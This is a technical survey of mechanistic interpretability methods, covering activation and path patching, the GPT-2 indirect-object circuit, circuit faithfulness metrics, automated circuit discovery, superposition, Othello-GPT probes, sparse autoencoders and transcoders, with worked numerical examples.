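When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect the landmark, the language of the sentence and the kind of fact that should follow. Ablating a component that handles any of these could change the answer. Activation patching lets researchers choose which of them to test, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the original sentence tests where it handles the language.

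In a Decision Transformer, the two inputs might differ only in the RTG. Suppose that the model turns left with an RTG of 1, the clean input, and right with an RTG of 0, the corrupted input. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right".
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one activation, such as a head's output at one position, with the saved clean one.
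4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat step 3 for other activations.

The restored logit difference expresses the result as a fraction of the gap between the two original runs:

$$\text{restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

If the clean difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −1, the results for four heads might be:

| Activation replaced | Patched logit difference | Restored |
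|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 0.75 |
| Head B | −1 | 0 |
| Head C | −2 | −0.25 |
| Head D | 4 | 1.25 |

Head A's output is enough to restore most of the preference for "left", and head B's output alone makes no difference. The other two rows show that the score can fall below 0 or exceed 1. The scores also don't have to add up to 1, because one head's effect may depend on another's. The two inputs should lead to clearly different decisions. If the clean and corrupted differences are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny change can produce a huge score.

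Damaging the model can also produce a high score. Suppose the clean difference is 3, the corrupted one is −3, and a patch disrupts the model so that "left" and "right" get equal logits. The patched difference is 0 and the score is 0.5, although the patch has restored nothing useful. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits too. They still trust logit differences more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

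Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results. If an output needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only A does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. That interpretation would be wrong if the output needs both the denoised component and another that is still corrupted.

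Denoising a late component also restores the effects of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer, but denoising the neuron does, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Noising identifies both, along with the embeddings of the two words.

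### Patching a single direction

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in an activation to test whether it represents a particular feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for the feature.

A two-number activation illustrates the problem. Let the first number be 1 when the agent should turn left and −1 when it should turn right, but suppose that no later component reads it. Later components do read the second number, but it is 0 on both inputs. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). If a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the corrupted activation becomes

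$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, which can push the model towards "left" through a pathway that was inactive in both original runs. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and have no effect, which would reveal the illusion in this example. Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace patching needs additional evidence, but they don't reject it altogether.

### Path patching

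Ordinary patching changes everything that a component influences. Suppose head A adds 2 to a logit difference directly and also guides head B, which adds another 1 as a result. If patching removes the relevant information from A's output, the logit difference falls by 3. Path patching separates the direct effect from the effect through B. To measure the influence of one head on a chosen receiver, such as another head's query, Wang and colleagues used this procedure:

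1. Run the model on the original input and on an altered one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run it on the original input again with the sending head's output from the altered run. Freeze every other head's output at its original value, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run it on the original input a last time, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one. Let everything after the receiver recompute.

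In the example, the path from A to the logits accounts for a fall of 2, and the path from A to B for a fall of 1. Because the MLPs recompute in step 2, a "direct" path can go through MLPs but not through another attention head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to any number of paths.

### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small simple unfinished sentences, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35.

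For mean ablation and path patching, "Interpretability in the Wild" used sentences with the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Activations averaged over these sentences keep the grammatical information but contain no sign that a name has appeared twice. Averages over the original sentences would have kept that sign, because each original sentence repeats a name.

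### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and used path patching to find the heads that affected them directly. They then looked for the heads that affected those heads, and so on. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the circuit uses 26 of the 144:

| Class | Heads | Attends | Found through its effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | The logits |
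| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last word to names | The logits |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous-token | 2 | From the word after the first "John" to that "John" | Induction heads' keys |
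| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | The logits, after ablation of the name movers |

Name movers attend to a name and copy it to the output. On average, they gave 59 per cent of their attention to the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Negative name movers also attend to names but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the model's predictions and reduces its loss when it is wrong.

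The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject). These heads write into the residual stream at the last word, where the name movers form their queries. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or its position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals differed. "Reversed" means that the signal pointed to the indirect object instead of the subject. The resulting logit differences were:

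| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position lowered the logit difference by 4.54, while reversing only the name lowered it by 1.78. The model therefore relies on both, but more on position. Lengthening the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two occurrences of "John" had almost no effect, so the signal probably encodes relative position.

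The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. In their usual role, induction heads at the second "John" would raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first "John". Here they mainly pass the position of the first "John" to later heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with reversed positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8 per cent of that effect. Two of the four induction heads passed the tests for prefix matching and copying on random repeated tokens, so a head's behaviour on such tokens doesn't determine what it does in a particular task.

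The explanation covers only the attention heads. GPT-2 Small could still do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated any one MLP other than the first, but it failed when they ablated all the MLPs after the first together. They didn't work out what those MLPs contribute. They also left some checks undone, such as whether the duplicate-token heads' weights match tokens with themselves.

### Heads that take over

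Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that there were no others. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. When they repeated the path patching, other heads now had a large direct effect on the logits. They used an arbitrary threshold to select eight of these as backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest have different attention patterns. The negative name movers also changed, and one began to contribute to the correct answer.

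Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that dropout might explain the backups. Dropout randomly disables parts of a model during training, which could lead the model to develop replacements for them.

Compensation makes an ablated head look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which other components made up for about 70 per cent of a lost contribution, so the ablation would show only the remaining 30 per cent. Path patching to the logits avoids this problem by freezing the other heads, which let Wang and colleagues find the name movers. However, it measures what a head contributes in a normal run, not how well the model would do without that head.

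### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the whole circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. They calculated $F(C)$ by mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The score is $|F(M) - F(C)|$, and lower is better. The circuit scored 0.46, which is 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, scored 0.1. Leaving out heads that work against the answer can hide the absence of heads that support it. For example, if the supporting heads add 6 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 2, the model's logit difference is 4. A circuit with two-thirds of the supporting contribution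 and none of the opposing heads also has a logit difference of 4.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the following difference should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task, and a researcher's circuit includes only one. The circuit is faithful, but if the researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still works.

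There are too many subsets to test them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, their circuit did well. But when they searched for the worst sets one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test. The smaller circuit failed it about as badly and did much worse on the easier versions.

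**Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Because of the backups, removing a single head may have little effect, so the test first removes a suitable set $K$. The score for a head $v$ is

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some heads contribute little.

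Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. If the model avoids names that appear twice, repeating the indirect object should make it fail more often. When they repeated it by adding "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model ranked the subject above the indirect object 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The figure was 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated the subject instead, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They noted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

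### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to apparently minor choices in how researchers ablate the parts of the model outside the circuit. They argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

To test the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside it with averages over sentences of the same template. These averages can still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit mainly has to select the right name. With zero ablation or an average over ordinary text, it would also have to determine that a name was needed. The circuit's score of 87 per cent therefore applies to the narrower task and isn't directly comparable with a score from a different ablation.

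*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to published circuits. One circuit, which completes parameter names in the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test. But removing 20 per cent of the connections from two circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model, so good performance doesn't show that a circuit contains only the connections it needs.

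### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests what each part of a circuit computes, as well as which parts matter. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph and matches its nodes to parts of the model. If, according to the explanation, a component checks only whether the first input number is greater than 3, then inputs starting with 5 and 8 should be interchangeable for it. The algorithm swaps in activations from such inputs throughout the model, and uses random inputs wherever the information shouldn't matter. It then measures how much of the model's performance remains, on a scale similar to the restored logit difference. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research recovered 88 per cent of performance with one combination of claims, but only 72 per cent with a more detailed explanation. For the induction heads of a two-layer model, the simple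 explanation based on matching one earlier token recovered 35 per cent. An explanation in which the heads can match three consecutive tokens and use several other sources of information recovered 86 per cent.

The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can accept an explanation that omits components working against the answer. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another commenter replied that an explanation of modular arithmetic in a toy model had held up well under the test. Decision Transformers trained on gridworlds are closer to toy models than to large ones.

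### Automated circuit discovery

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for important connections. It works backwards from the output, replacing the activation carried by each connection with its value from a corrupted input. If this increases the difference between the circuit's and the full model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. However, it tended to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely, and its results depended on the choice of metric and corrupted inputs. On two small transformers built to follow known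 algorithms, it did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation, even though corrupted activations are the more realistic replacement.

ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, explains. For an activation $a$, the estimate is

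$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit difference}}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. This assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two activations. As with the induction head's attention, the estimate can be badly wrong where a softmax is nearly flat. A later version reduces this problem by combining gradients from several points between the two runs.

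*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, supports using attribution methods to find circuits. It also casts doubt on whether sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features, help locate variables that researchers already know a model uses.

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose which heads of GPT-2 Small to ablate. The agent's reward was the damage to a chosen task minus the damage to predictions on ordinary text. On the indirect-object task, its ten most frequent choices included three of the four S-inhibition heads but no name movers. This is as expected, because ablating one name mover does little damage when backup heads can take over. One of the three original name movers ranked 138th of 144 when Khadka tested every head separately. The agent finds single points of failure, which aren't necessarily the heads that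 perform the most recognisable part of the computation.

Khadka also reports that the agent achieved 96 per cent of the best possible score on a task it hadn't trained on. But the agent could test five candidates at each of up to 50 steps, for a total of up to 250 ablations, whereas testing every head once takes only 144. With one candidate per step and no information about the task, it scored 1.47, compared with 1.40 for random choices, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

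Well-known circuits are also a poor test for language-model agents, because an agent that remembers a circuit can appear to discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit by referring to published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

### Models with sparser weights

In 2025, OpenAI researchers instead trained models whose circuits would be easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models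 with the same overall prediction loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, which are individual neurons or channels. An early MLP produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key, to find the mark, and the second as a value, to copy its type to the end of the string.

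Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside each circuit with its average over the whole training distribution. Unlike Wang and colleagues' averages, these don't preserve the template of a particular task. The circuits still performed well, and removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance.

Another circuit helped to predict an error. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. The full model did fail on longer nested lists, which is good evidence that the explanation holds outside the examples used to find the circuit.

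Sparse models are inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Keeping their circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is also hard. Neither limit would matter much for a Decision Transformer trained on a small gridworld. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations, but they describe those results as preliminary.

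## Features as directions in the residual stream (2022 to 2026)

Patching a head's whole output can show that the head matters, but not which part of the output later layers use. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, for example, pass on a name and a position in the same vector. To separate such signals, researchers usually look for a direction in the residual stream for each one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when a model has more features to store than it has dimensions.

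### The linear representation hypothesis

Suppose a gridworld agent's residual stream has two dimensions, and the model uses (1, 0) for "there is a key ahead" and (0, 1) for "the door is open". When both are true, the stream contains (1, 1). A later layer can check for the key by taking the dot product with (1, 0), whatever the state of the door. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent many properties of their inputs in this way. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

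$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation, $\rho_j(x)$ is the value of property $j$ for the input $x$, and $w_j$ is that property's direction. The properties themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from properties to activation has to be linear.

The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) lists more recent examples from models trained only to predict the next token, including the truth of statements, the latitude and longitude of places, and the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. Another reason to expect directions is that heads and MLPs read the stream through matrices. A single row of weights is enough to read a direction, while any other format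 would need extra layers to decode.

If all the directions had to be at right angles, a stream of 128 numbers could hold only 128 features. Superposition means storing more features than that by using directions that are not all at right angles. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

### Two features in one dimension

The toy model compresses a list of $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover the list:

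$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $h$ corresponds to an activation such as the residual stream. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

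$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

With two features and one dimension, the model can store both by setting $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$. The features then pull the single number $h$ in opposite directions:

| Input | $h$ | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, 0) |

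The model recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur at full strength, they cancel, and the model can't distinguish this input from an empty one. The scheme therefore helps only if the features rarely occur together.

Comparing two expected losses shows how rarely the features must be active for storing both to be better than storing one. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, and the features have importance 1 and $I$. If both are stored, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values when both features are active. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the expected loss is $p^2(1+I)/6$. The alternative, $W = [1, 0]$, stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs the average value, $p/2$, for the second, so its expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$.

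| Probability active | Importance of second feature | Loss, storing both | Loss, storing only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

If two features are equally important, storing both is better whenever each is active less than 4/7 of the time. A less important feature must be rarer for storing it to be worth the interference it causes to the more important one.

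Elhage and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of sparsity and importance. The models either ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The boundaries are sharp because, in the formulas, the best weights jump from one solution to another where two loss curves cross.

Without the ReLU, the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), and the error on the second feature would cancel the benefit of storing it. A linear model of this kind never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. In a transformer, the non-linear steps that read the stream, such as MLP neurons, play the ReLU's role.

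### Antipodal pairs and other shapes

Two features whose directions are exact opposites, like 1 and −1 above, form an antipodal pair. Elhage and colleagues found many such pairs in larger toy models. When a model with five dimensions was trained on dense data with 20 features of decreasing importance, it represented the five most important features in one dimension each and did not represent the rest. With sparser data, the less important features shared dimensions, in antipodal pairs at first and in more complicated arrangements as sparsity increased further.

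Opposite directions work well because, in very sparse data, a nonzero input usually has only one active feature, and the ReLU removes the negative interference it causes. Three features in a plane can also avoid positive interference by pointing 120 degrees apart, so that activating one adds −0.5 to each of the others. Five features in a plane can't avoid it. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature adds about 0.31 to each neighbour. The model removes this interference with a negative bias and lengthens its vectors to offset the bias's effect on the active feature.

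To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues used

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has $D = 1$. In an antipodal pair, each feature has $D = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In the triangle, $D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, and in the pentagon it is 2/5. When they trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at these fractions and a few others. They thought the pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably depended at least partly on the toy model.

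Interference also makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If the output for one feature responds slightly to many others, an adversary can change that output by adding a little of each. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also adds a ReLU to the compressed layer, so that the layer has neurons instead of arbitrary directions. Many neurons responded to a single feature when the data was dense, but more of them responded to several as the data became sparser, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and the fronts of cars. The toy models show that superposition can produce such neurons, but not that it is the only cause.

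### When features occur together

The toy features were mostly independent of one another, but real features are not. In a gridworld, for example, a square that contains a key can't also contain a ball, and a wall on the left may always come with a door on the right. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that often occur together at right angles. When there was too little room for right angles, the models placed the two directions close together, and when there was even less room, they merged them into one.

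Superposition is isotropic if features spread out as far apart as possible, and anisotropic if related features form clusters. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) reports both kinds, including antipodal pairs, in the embeddings of a small Decision Transformer.

Prieto and colleagues argue that the usual account treats interference too much as noise. If two features always have the same value, a model with one dimension can use $W = [1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2]$. Each output is then half its own feature plus half the other:

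$$W^T W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The input (1, 1), which $[1, -1]$ loses, returns (1, 1). Interference supplies half of each output value. The input (1, 0) would return (0.5, 0.5), but that input never occurs in these data. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because it needs no ReLU.

They tested the idea on Wikipedia text. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the toy model was trained to compress and recover that list. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports or names. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but they returned when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours shared directions because storing $d$ features separately requires a total squared weight of about $d$, whereas projecting them onto $m$ shared dimensions requires only $m$.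 The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as other researchers had found in language models, and "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas".

A circle needs two dimensions, so the months are also an example of a feature that a single direction can't fully describe. Such features may be uncommon. In a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a researcher reported that among about 2,000 clusters of features from the language model Mistral-7B, only the days of the week and the months had a clearly interesting shape. The researcher added that the search method may have missed others.

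*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* points out that the evidence for superposition in language models is mostly indirect. The main evidence is that methods that assume superposition find interpretable directions.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT became an important test of whether features are directions, because for a time it looked like a counterexample. Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), where they trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

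Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. For a model trained on randomly generated games, linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the model's best layer. This suggested that the model tracked the board, but not with one direction per square and colour.

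An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the other colour, then let the model continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which the model can't have memorised.

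In 2023, Neel Nanda found that a linear probe could recover the board state after all if it classified discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, rather than black or white. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes this exchange as an apparent counterexample that a different choice of features resolved.

The algebra explains why the original linear probes failed. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc belongs to the player about to move if $m = ct$ is 1:

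| Player to move | Disc | $t$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | 1 |

If the model stores $m$ along a direction, the colour is $c = mt$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives this product in all four rows, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. A linear probe for colour would work if it were applied only to Black's turns, when $c = m$.

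Nanda's linear probes were about 99 per cent accurate in the later layers. Moving the residual stream along a probe's direction changed the model's predictions as if the disc had changed sides. Representing discs as "mine" and "theirs" suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Elhage and colleagues had noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A gridworld agent might likewise represent a wall as on its left instead of to the north, and a linear probe for compass directions would then fail.

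A model can represent the board without having learned the rules of Othello in a general form. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the model works out the board with many narrow rules, each for a particular move and arrangement of nearby discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models on new tasks that depended on the board. The models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. These findings are compatible with the probe results, since a model could compute most squares correctly with local rules and still generalise differently from a player who knew the rules of the game.

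### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher thinks to test. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction and each $f_i(x)$ is the activation of one unit, given by

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)_i$$

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, so that few units are active at once. The units usually far outnumber the dimensions of $x$.

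In the one-dimensional example, a sparse autoencoder could recover both features with two units, $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, whose directions are 1 and −1. If both features are fully active, $h$ is 0 and both units output 0, because the model has already lost the information the autoencoder would need. The autoencoder therefore relies on the same sparsity that made superposition worthwhile.

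Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 units, and many were much more specific, including one for Arabic script. The group found similar units when they repeated the process on a model with a different random starting point. For a typical unit, the correlation with its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

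The number of units in the autoencoder affects which features appear. With 512 units, only one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did: one favoured letters, one digits and one encoded plain text. Bricken and colleagues had not known to look for the third. They conjecture that the model contains many closely related features and that a small autoencoder merges them.

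Another explanation is that the autoencoder creates some of the narrower units to reduce its penalty. Suppose a model stores "red" and "square" in perpendicular directions. Representing a red square with separate "red" and "square" units, each with an activation of 1, gives a penalty of 2. A single "red square" unit pointing between them needs an activation of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If red squares are common, training can favour the combined unit even though the model has no such feature.

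Bricken and colleagues had also tried to avoid the problem by training models with very sparse activations, but found that neurons could still respond to several features. They explain this with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or 0.82. If it responds to A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Responding to two inputs therefore gives a lower loss, even with only one neuron and no overlap between feature directions.

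### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, but not how an MLP produced it. Transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLPs, are more useful for circuit analysis because of the way their units connect, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain. At the same token, the direct contribution of unit $i$ in one layer to unit $k$ in a later layer is

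$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_k\big)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the first unit's activation, $d_i$ the direction it writes and $e_k$ the direction the later unit reads. If $d_i$ is (1, 2) and $e_k$ is (0.5, 1), the connection is 2.5, and an activation of 3 contributes 7.5. The connection of 2.5 doesn't depend on the input. With a sparse autoencoder on each side of an ordinary MLP, the strength of the connection would change from one input to the next.

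The same idea can show what a unit responds to without any example text. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of $e_k$ with every token's embedding and found that one unit in GPT-2 Small responded most strongly to "owsky", "chenko", "kowski" and other endings of mainly Polish surnames. They then interpreted 50 random units of a transcoder and 50 of a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the autoencoder units, so transcoders were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

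Superposition makes it hard to draw one circuit diagram for a whole model from its fixed connections. In the triangle of three features, each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the others. The weights therefore connect features that may be unrelated, and a researcher reading only the weights can't tell these connections from useful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding this problem was their group's main reason for studying attribution graphs, which describe the computation on a single input.

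An attribution graph has a node for each active transcoder unit, input token and likely output. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a program that computes these graphs. It can trace a single logit or the difference between two logits, and the second option would suit a choice between two actions. Extra nodes represent the error between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation. If much of the effect comes from these error nodes, the graph may miss an important mechanism. Users can also change a unit's activation and rerun the model to test the graph, since an edge is only a prediction of what such a change would do.

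*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, checks circuit tracing on the year-completion task from the ACDC tests, using the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found MLP neurons that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to the outputs of several later MLPs, and built a graph for this sentence.

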